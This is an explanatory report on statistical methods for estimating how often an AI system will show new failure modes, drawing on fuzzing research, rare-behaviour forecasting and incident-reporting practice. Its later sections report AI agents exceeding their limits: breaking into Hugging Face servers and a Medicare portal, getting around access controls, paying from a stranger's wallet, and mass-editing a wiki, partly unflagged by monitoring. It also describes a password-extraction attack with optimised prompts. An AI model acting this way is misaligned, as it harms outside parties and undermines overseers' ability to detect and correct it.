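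Keeping only the latest 50 incidents raises the Good-Turing estimate even if nothing has changed. In the spread-out version of the example log, 50 incidents would contain about 10.6 singletons on average, which doubles the estimate to 21%. The estimate rises because failure modes that appeared only in the discarded incidents count as new again.

The estimate also becomes less stable, because adding or removing one singleton now changes it by 2 percentage points instead of 0.5. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, call such estimates fragile and correct them by moving them towards 50%, more strongly when singletons account for much of the observed probability. With their settings, the correction would move an estimate of 21% to at most 21.6%, so it does little to make up for the lost data.

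The company can avoid the doubling by keeping the full list of known failure modes and counting how many of the latest 50 incidents added to it. In a stable log, this count would be about five, or 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The Good-Turing estimate from the whole log has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The recent count is therefore the better estimate only if changes in the system have made the whole-log estimate wrong by more than three or four points.

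Late reporting makes the recent count even less reliable. In the autonomous-vehicle data of Abraham and colleagues, incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, so the latest part of a log can also be the least complete.

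## How such estimates have performed when tested

No published study appears to have fitted a Pitman-Yor process to a log of AI incidents and compared its forecast with the incidents that followed. In the nearest tests, software engineers have used the Good-Turing estimator to predict how often automated testing will find something new, and AI researchers have forecast a language model's worst responses from a small sample of queries.

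### Software testing as species discovery

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and detects crashes. If a week of fuzzing produces no crash, the operator would like to know the chance that the next input will cause one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a species-sampling problem. Each input is a specimen, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. The Good-Turing estimator then estimates the chance that the next input takes a new path.

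If no crash has occurred yet, a crash would be a new species, so its probability cannot exceed the probability of finding a new species. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme notes that this argument covers only errors that the monitoring software can recognise and inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs, with ten campaigns of 100 hours for each. He forecast the total number of paths each campaign would have found 30 minutes to four hours later. In the first 12 hours the average error ranged from 20% too low to 50% too high, and after that it stayed within about 8%. Because these are percentages of the total, even a small one can exceed the number of new paths found in the next four hours. If a campaign has found 7,000 paths, for example, an 8% error is 560 paths. The estimated chance of a new path varied little between campaigns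 on the same program, but this agreement doesn't show that the estimate was right.

### Good-Turing against later inputs

In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) compared the estimate with later test results. They switched off the fuzzer's feedback, so that every input came from the same distribution, and tested eight programs 20 times each. After n inputs, they counted how many of the next n reached code that the first n had not. For the example log, the equivalent would be to count how many of the next 200 incidents belong to failure modes absent from the present log.

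The Good-Turing estimator's average error was larger than the true value for seven of the eight programs, and 16 times the true value for the worst. The errors were large because a single input reaches many pieces of code. An input that enters an unexplored part of the program can create hundreds of singletons at once, and the estimator counts them all. Lee and Böhme instead counted the inputs that contained at least one singleton. Two statisticians had devised this method for Chinese poetry, where rare characters tend to appear together. The table shows one run on Freetype2, a font library.

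| Time into the run | Singletons | Inputs containing a singleton | Later inputs that reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 10 minutes | 207 | 55 | 52 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

The third column predicts the fourth almost perfectly. The argument that removes one incident at a time explains why, since an input reached something that no other input reached if and only if it contains a singleton. A company that assigns several failure modes to an incident can likewise count the incidents that contain a singleton. If its log of 200 incidents has 20 singletons in only 12 incidents, the chance that the next incident shows at least one new failure mode is about 12/200, or 6%, instead of 20/200, or 10%. With one failure mode per incident, the number of singletons equals the number of incidents that contain one.

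The predictions were less reliable when there were few singletons. In a run on Libpng, an image library, eight inputs contained a singleton after one hour, and ten later inputs reached new code. After six hours the numbers were nine and one, and after 24 hours six and three. The example log has 20 singletons, a number between those for the two programs. The large number of inputs a fuzzer runs does little to reduce the relative error, which depends mainly on the number of singletons.

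Lee and Böhme also compared the estimates with the chance of finding a new bug in four programs with known bugs. Even the improved estimator's average error was between 38 and 348 times the true value, because most new code contains no bug. A company's incident log would have the same problem if it included all unusual behaviour, but not if every entry were a failure.

### When the tester adapts

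Most fuzzers in use are greybox fuzzers, which keep any input that reaches new code and modify it to produce later inputs. Rare behaviour therefore becomes more likely as testing goes on, and counts from earlier inputs understate the chance of finding something new. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk. If an engineer stops when such an estimate falls to the permitted level, the campaign might need to be orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

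They proposed two kinds of correction, which Lee and Böhme later tested on the same eight programs. One uses only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last kept a new input. It underestimated the chance of novelty for every program, by a factor of at least 100 and typically about 2,600. The other makes a separate estimate for each kept input and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. Its results were typically about 70 times too high, and still about 33 times too high after Lee and Böhme adapted it to count inputs instead of pieces of code.

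The same bias would affect an incident log compiled by testers who build each attack on the last one that worked. These results give little reason to expect a simple correction to remove it.

### False peaks

Estimating the total number of categories is harder than predicting one step ahead. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) tested seven estimators of the number of code blocks that a fuzzer could ever reach. For five small programs, a million inputs reached every reachable block, so the estimates could be compared with the true total. After an initial period, six of the seven estimators were at most 15% too high on average.

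On six larger programs, the estimators predicted totals that the fuzzer later passed, which Liyanage and colleagues call false peaks. After one day on the video software ffmpeg, the fuzzer had reached 15,296 blocks, and the estimated totals ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. After a week, it had reached 22,555. On the JSON library jsoncpp, all seven estimators gave a total of 1,095 after three hours, exactly the number the fuzzer had already reached, but it had reached 1,124 after a week.

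The fuzzer's adaptation explains only part of this. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated inputs from the frequencies they had recorded over a week, which fixed both the distribution and the true total. The estimates still contained almost no information about the total until the simulated campaign had reached a tenth of the length needed to find everything.

Their data are also relevant to the choice of prior. In week-long campaigns on 32 programs, the number of code branches reached levelled off for only one. For 22 programs, it rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in campaign length, as the number of categories does under a Dirichlet process. Böhme's path counts for the program libxml2 grew faster. The fuzzer found about 1,600 new paths between hours 6 and 48 and about 3,200 between hours 100 and 800, though both periods are eightfold increases in time.

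The number of libxml2 paths rose by a factor of only 1.3 in the first period and 1.4 in the second, whereas a Pitman-Yor process with α = 0.5 would eventually give a factor of 2.8. The comparison is loose because the fuzzers adapted and an input can reach many branches, but these results don't support the idea that software failures generally follow a power law with α near 0.5.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose larger tests in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*. They will generate 100 programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, whose reachable code is known by construction, and check how often the 90% confidence intervals of twelve estimators contain the true amount. For 32 real programs, they will group the inputs into time blocks of different lengths, such as 15 and 60 minutes. The estimated total should stay about the same, so a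 large change would suggest that the estimator is unreliable. A company could apply this check to its own log by grouping incidents first by day and then by week.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a proposed rule for when adaptation stops mattering. Under this rule, estimates become reliable once the number of singletons has fallen to the number of categories seen exactly twice. The spread-out version of the example log, with 20 singletons and five modes seen twice, is far from that point. Both papers are registered reports, which describe a study before researchers carry it out, so neither contains results.

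### A bound on undiscovered defects

A fuzzer's frequencies reflect how a machine generates inputs, but the decision to release a product depends on what its users will do. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the Good-Turing formula to users' reports from a beta test, a trial release to a limited group. It treats each report as an independent draw from a fixed population of users, and each distinct defect as a category. If s defects are reported exactly once among n reports, the bound is s/n.

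A Good-Turing estimate can be made without knowing how many defects exist or how often each occurs, but the number of reports about a defect must reflect how many users encountered it.

Their argument uses an urn in which each colour stands for a defect. The urn contains some ordinary colours and a reservoir in which every ball has a colour of its own. A defect with two or more reports must be an ordinary colour, while a defect with only one report, a singleton, could be either. If the s singletons have total probability Q and are all ordinary colours, the product of their probabilities is at most (Q/s)ˢ. If they all come from the reservoir, the product is replaced by Qˢ, which is sˢ times larger. The likelihood is therefore highest when every singleton comes from the reservoir, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reservoir's probability is s/n, the fraction of the n draws that were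 singletons. But some singletons are ordinary defects that happened to appear once, so s/n is too high on average.

That conclusion is correct, but the excess is less than 0.2 percentage points for 200 reports, as already noted for the Good-Turing estimator. In a single sample, s/n can easily be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common defects, and s/n was at least as large as the true missing mass in only 53% of samples of 25 reports and 57% of samples of 50. The proportion rose to 89% with 100 reports, but most of those samples had no defects left to find.

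A manager who treated s/n as an upper limit could therefore be wrong almost half the time. For the example log, 10% is a central estimate, and the standard error of 2.6 points from the spread-out version gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 14%.

The word "user" can also be misleading, because if n counts only reports, s/n is a share of encounters with defects and leaves out everyone who met none. In the example log, s/n would be the 10% of incidents, not the 2 per million sessions.

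Some defects can't be observed until others are fixed. A user whose app crashes at sign-in, for example, can't reach the faults on later screens. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the bound already covers these hidden defects, because they can affect no more users than the crash does. This holds only while the crash remains, and they say that the bound applies to the software in its current state. But developers usually fix what a beta test finds before they release the product. Suppose the crash accounts for 30 of 200 reports. It is not a singleton, so it adds nothing to s/n, but once it is fixed, the users behind those 15% of reports could encounter defects that nobody has seen.

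The study by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas uses only simulated data. They explain that public bug archives are unsuitable because most defects get a single report no matter how many users they affect, and because an archive combines many versions of a program. A real test would need crash reports that the software sends automatically.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The second group of tests concerns language models directly but does not count categories. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a named behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses a query 999 times may comply the thousandth time, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. This probability can be measured even if no response in the test was harmful.

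The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each query in an evaluation set of perhaps 1,000.
2. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
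4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that a larger deployment would include.

Suppose the line puts the riskiest query in 100 at a probability of 0.1% and the riskiest in 1,000 at 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 3.1 for 10,000 and 2.0 for 100,000. The forecast probabilities are 4.6% and 13%.

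Jones and colleagues tested this method on four models from Anthropic, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so a minority must have missed by far more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

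The method did better at forecasting how often a query would exceed a given probability, and was off by a factor of about six or seven on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

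In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, and nobody adapted the queries to the model's responses. Jones and colleagues left the effect of a change in the queries for later work. The deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set.

### A rare kind of input

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The risk score was based on the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest deployment score was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for the riskiest of 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

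Random error is unlikely to explain eleven misses in the same direction. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error tends to make this forecast too high, because the method treats the top scores in a small sample as slightly more common than they usually are. The shape of the tail is a more likely explanation. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks.

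In an experiment built around the second possibility, a model has to keep a password secret while users try to extract it. Most of the prompts follow ordinary templates, but 0.32% end in text that an algorithm has optimised to break the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. Two models could respond identically to those and very differently to the optimised ones, so no forecast based on the ordinary prompts alone could be right for both. The impossibility theorem for the missing mass relies on a similar pair of systems that produce the same log.

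Counting kinds of prompt would not have solved the problem. If the ordinary kinds each appear several times among the 44 prompts, the Good-Turing estimate is zero whenever the optimised kind is absent. It is 1/44, or 2.3%, in the roughly 12% of samples that contain exactly one optimised prompt. Across samples, the estimates average about 0.28%, the correct expected missing mass, but no individual estimate is close to it.

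Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the models to reduce the forecast error instead of changing the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the fine-tuning on the WildChat prompts cut it by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The training sets contained the same rare kinds of prompt as the tests, so these results do not show that the fine-tuning works for kinds the developer has never seen.

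### Named behaviours and unnamed failures

Tail extrapolation can give a warning before the first failure, but it needs a behaviour named in advance, a way to score how close each input comes to producing it, and access to the model. The reviewer who feared that the assistant would leak one customer's data to another could use this method before launch by scoring a sample of sessions for the probability of a leak.

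Category counts require none of this preparation. The 20 kinds of failure seen only once in the example log provide evidence about failures that nobody has imagined, and reviewers only have to recognise a new kind of failure when it occurs. But the system must already have failed many times. The resulting estimate also doesn't distinguish among new kinds of failure, while tail extrapolation can focus on the behaviour that matters most.

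A company could use both, but it should not add the results together. If no leak has occurred yet, leaks are already part of the estimated 2.1 novel failures per million sessions.

The company can also use the log to detect a bad forecast. If tail extrapolation had predicted 0.5 leaks per million sessions, the company would have expected five leaks in 10 million sessions. The chance of seeing none would then be less than 1%, assuming leaks occur independently and are always logged. A forecast of 0.05 per million would pass this test easily, since it implies a 61% chance of no leaks, but the company could not use the log to distinguish it from a forecast ten times lower.

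## Which AI incidents reach a log and which are lost

The company in the example has so far recorded every incident, but real logs contain only some. The chance that an incident is logged, called its logging probability, also differs between failure modes, so the recorded incidents are not a fair sample of all incidents.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

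An incident reaches the log only if it passes all six filters, so the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose a conspicuous failure has an 80% chance of passing each filter and an inconspicuous one has a 50% chance. About 26% of the conspicuous failures would reach the log, but only 1.6% of the inconspicuous ones. If the two failure modes were equally common, the conspicuous one would appear in the log about 17 times as often.

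These percentages are invented. Mengesha and colleagues give none, but they rank incidents by how likely they are to be included. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking person with resources ranks high, as when a self-driving car kills someone and a regulator investigates. Their example of slow harm spread over many people, which ranks low, is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern.

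### What each filter removes

Many AI failures look like successes. An invented citation seems fine until someone looks it up, and a rejected borrower can't see a pattern across postcodes from one refusal. Developers with complete records can miss failures too. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the automated grader that checked the model's work did not consistently flag this.

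People who notice the harm may not connect it to AI. The rejected borrower may blame the bank's staff or their own credit history. Mengesha and colleagues expect cases of algorithmic bias to have a moderate chance of being logged when the victims go to court, since a lawsuit identifies the system and creates a public record.

Records can also disappear. In early September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Outsiders could hardly have reconstructed the episode without that history.

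OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident. People who hold records of incidents often have reasons to keep them private, and some deliberately conceal them. Governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents to protect national security. Attackers don't announce that they used AI, and their failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues therefore could not determine whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more or less harmful per use.

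A reported incident still has to be submitted to a database, and a few people do much of this work. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in articles they come across about incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that in May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of the database's 657 incidents. They also found that in the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, 47% of the incidents came from the United States, 6% from China and 2% from India. Some of that difference may reflect where companies use AI, but the collections also depend heavily on English-language news.

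News coverage also favours novelty. The first lawyer to cite an invented case makes headlines, but the hundredth may not, so a common failure mode can look like a singleton in a database built from news.

The last filter is the definition of an incident. The OECD runs a monitor that lists incidents separately from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A loose definition lets in entries that are not failures, such as the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which is about a company reorganisation. Entries also vary in scope. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines the losses of users around the world in one entry.

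### Four kinds of log

The filters differ between logs, because different people write them for different reasons.

| Kind of log | Who writes it | What triggers an entry | Is exposure known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public database built from news | Volunteers, editors or software | A published report, usually in the news | No |
| Developer's internal monitoring | The developer | An automated flag, a complaint or a later review | Yes, but only to the developer |
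| Developer's published reports | The developer | A decision to publish | Usually not |
| Mandatory reports to a regulator | The company that the law covers | An event above a legal threshold | Sometimes, as with miles driven |

Public databases cover the widest range of harms, but their totals depend on how they are built. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. The monitor's software groups news articles about the same event, but only within four days, so a later article can create a second entry. The team also searched the monitor for 2025 cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, which fell to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles.

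The choice of database can therefore determine which incidents a researcher sees. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They excluded duplicates, so an incident that appeared in two databases may count towards only one of these totals.

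The AI Incident Database has tried to supply the technical details that news reports omit by collecting responses from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response since the effort began in 2023.

A developer's internal monitoring is the closest real equivalent to the example log, because the developer can count sessions as well as failures. Which failures the developer finds depends on which conversations it searches and what it searches for. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT caused it. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It would also miss failures that don't upset the user, such as an invented citation that the user is happy with.

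OpenAI also monitors agents as they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag only means someone should review the agent's actions. The number of flags is therefore not the number of incidents. To find out how they are related, a company would have to review a sample of both flagged and unflagged sessions.

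### OpenAI's published incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The timing suggests that one conspicuous case can bring others to light. If so, disclosure dates are weak evidence of when failures occurred.

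On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for publishing such cases, with six initial reports. By 16 October there were 19. Forlini found that most of these incidents occurred in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The incidents ranged from January to 6 October.

The four reports added that week all described incidents in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model being tested found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

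The incidents may be concentrated in May and June because the agents misbehaved more often then, or because OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. There may also have been fewer incidents later, because the company has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation. It has also extended its monitoring to all evaluation and reinforcement-learning traffic, which implies that some of this traffic previously went unmonitored. With delays of two or three months, some incidents from the autumn may not have come to light by October.

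The published series is probably also incomplete. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This number can't be compared directly with the 19 reports, because one incident can affect many organisations and one report can cover several events.

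People outside OpenAI also can't turn the 19 reports into a rate. The cases described above occurred in training or testing, so the number of customer sessions would be the wrong denominator. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, but dividing 19 by that number would assume that every failure was published.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting removes some of the company's discretion. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The table describes two of these laws and an older US order on vehicle crashes, and shows which version of each it uses.

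| Rule | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (adopted 2024) | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
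| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| US crash-reporting order (June 2025 version) | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Crashes soon after the system was in use that kill someone, send someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag | 5 days after learning of the crash |

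The thresholds exclude most of the failure modes in a log like the example, because an assistant that invents a citation or deletes a customer's files would rarely cause any of the harms in the table. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events such as the wiki incident.

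Even reports that meet a threshold may not reach a public log. Mengesha and colleagues note that under the EU rules, reports go to different authorities and nobody is required to combine or publish them, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. The crash order is more useful to a statistician because the regulator publishes the reports and some companies' mileage is known. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in their highest tier of evidence, direct measurement.

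### The Medicare portal breach

A breach of an Australian government statistics portal shows how long an incident can take to pass through the filters. The agency Services Australia runs the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

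| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
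| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar, provisional statement from Albanese.

It took OpenAI up to 54 days to detect and document the breach, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email, and the public 97 days after the breach. A reporting deadline could have shortened only part of this delay. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But such deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks before anyone noticed the breach.

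The case is also more visible than most. An outside organisation owned the server, OpenAI kept records of the agent's actions, and a prime minister eventually spoke about it publicly. Few of these conditions would have held if the agent had made a similar error in a private customer's files.

### How much goes missing

In the largest measurement of how rarely companies report their own failures, Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) appeared in a financial filing by a company involved. The low number is unsurprising, because these filings are not meant to be incident logs and companies have to include only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

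Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether this gap could arise simply because companies mention some risks more often than others. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year and counted how many matched an earlier disclosure. After shuffling, 54% of the system failures and 29% of the social harms matched, compared with 62% and 1% in the actual data.

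Companies are disclosing more types of risk. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the study covers only incidents recorded in a public database, so it can't measure how many were never recorded there. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

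To estimate how many incidents go unreported, researchers need a count that does not depend on reports. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published data on how often its models responded badly. The team extended these figures to all chatbots and estimated that US users sought such support in about 12 million conversations in 2025 and got a bad response in about 4 million of them.

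For the same year, the AI Incident Database contained 12 matching entries. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were general accounts of the problem. That is one entry about an individual for roughly every 670,000 conversations estimated to have included a bad response.

This ratio is not the share of comparable incidents that go unreported, because most of the conversations probably led to no visible injury and the database mainly records cases that did. The 4 million may also be too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations. But even if the true number were 40,000, the database would contain about one individual case for every 6,700 of them.

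The trend in the database is also misleading. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of conversations with a bad response rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, so the estimated share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. That decline is uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their inputs, use grew and harm per conversation fell in 59% of their simulations, both rose in 10%, and the rest gave no clear result.

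## What censored logging does to the estimate

Suppose the company in the example logs each incident with probability 0.2, whatever its failure mode. The log still holds 200 incidents in 40 failure modes, but about 1,000 incidents occurred in the same 10 million sessions. In practice, the logging probability usually varies by failure mode, but this simple case shows which results still hold when incidents go unlogged.

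### Equal loss

An incident of any kind has a 0.2 chance of reaching the log, and the chance that an incident both belongs to failure mode j and reaches the log is 0.2 × pⱼ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives pⱼ, so logged incidents fall into failure modes in the same proportions as all incidents. The log is therefore a smaller but fair sample, and the missing mass is still about 10.4%.

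The Pitman-Yor process can still be used when incidents are lost at random. Balocchi and colleagues describe a property called consistency, which means that deleting the last of n + 1 incidents leaves groups with the same distribution as those formed by n incidents. Since the order of incidents carries no information, losing 800 of 1,000 at random has the same effect as stopping after 200.

The estimated novel-failure rate, however, is too low by a factor of five. The true incident rate is about 100 per million sessions rather than 20, so novel failures occur at 10.4 per million rather than 2.1. The company cannot detect this error from the log. If it knew only that its logging probability was between 0.1 and 0.4, the novel-failure rate could be anywhere from 5.2 to 21 per million, even before allowing for sampling error.

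Censored logging also makes per-session forecasts too low for what users will meet. Over the next 10 million sessions, the log should gain about 17 new failure modes, as forecast earlier. But users will meet about 61 failure modes that are absent from the present log, because 1,000 incidents will occur and only 200 of them will be logged.

Even if incidents of every kind are equally likely to go unlogged, the missing mass includes both failure modes that have happened without being logged and failure modes that have never happened. The 800 unlogged incidents are further draws from the same urn, so they raise the expected weight of the black ball from 21 to about 46.9 and the total weight from 201 to 1,001. The chance that the next incident is of a kind that has never happened is therefore 46.9/1,001, or 4.7%, compared with 10.4% for a kind that nobody has logged.

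More than half of the missing mass therefore belongs to about 52 failure modes that have already occurred. The 10.4% is the right figure for a company that wants to know how often it will face a failure it has no record of. Of that, 4.7% belongs to modes that had not yet occurred, so even a perfect search of old sessions could not have found them.

Better logging can make an unchanged system look worse. If the company doubled its logging probability to 0.4, the next 10 million sessions would add about 31 new failure modes to the log instead of 17. Geneticists have a similar problem when they move from a pilot study to a larger one with different equipment. *More for less* (Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues, 2019) gives a Bayesian forecast of new genetic variants that allows for such a change. Sequencing machines read each position in a genome many times, and the forecast counts a variant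 as found only if enough reads show it. Within a study, every variant a person carries has the same detection probability φ, but φ can differ between the two studies.

In one test on cancer data, Masoero and colleagues halved the average number of reads from 100 to 50 but still required 45 to show the variant. This lowers φ from almost 1 to about 0.76 by their formula. Their forecast was more accurate than two methods that could not account for the change. However, they simulated the loss of reads and knew φ from the experiment's settings. A company would have to know its logging probability before and after the change.

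### Unequal loss

Now let each failure mode j have its own logging probability rⱼ. An incident belongs to mode j and reaches the log with probability rⱼpⱼ, so the probability that a logged incident belongs to mode j is

qⱼ = rⱼpⱼ / Σ rᵢpᵢ

where the sum covers all failure modes. The log is a fair sample from the qⱼ, not from the pⱼ. A failure mode that is easy to notice takes up more of the log than it does of the incidents.

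*Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments* (McLaren, Willis and Callahan, 2019) uses the same formula for bacteria. Laboratories measure the mix of species in a sample by sequencing its DNA, but some species yield DNA more readily than others. These differences multiply across laboratory steps, much as the chances of passing each filter multiply for an AI incident. In a hypothetical example, three equally common species with detection efficiencies in the ratio 1 : 18 : 6 appear to make up 4%, 72% and 24% of the sample.

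To test the formula, McLaren and colleagues reanalysed 71 samples that other researchers had mixed from equal amounts of two to seven species. As the formula predicts, the error in the ratio between two species stayed about the same from sample to sample. The error in a single species' share varied greatly and even changed direction, because it depends on which other species are present.

A constant bias need not cancel out when a company compares this year's log with last year's. McLaren and colleagues show how this can happen with a bacterial example, in which the third species falls from 33% of one sample to 20% of another while its measured share rises from 24% to 42%. The second sample also looks more evenly mixed than the first, although the first is perfectly even. *Bayesian nonparametric dependent model for partially replicated data* (2014), a study of fuel spills and species diversity,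 argues that its model need not account for imperfect detection because diversity is its main concern. The bacterial example suggests that ignoring imperfect detection is safe only when detection is about equally good for every species.

For an incident log, the 10.4% estimate is the probability that the next *logged* incident will be of a new failure mode. As long as the logging process stays the same, later log entries should match it. A company could therefore check its estimate against later entries, find it accurate, and still be badly wrong about incidents in general.

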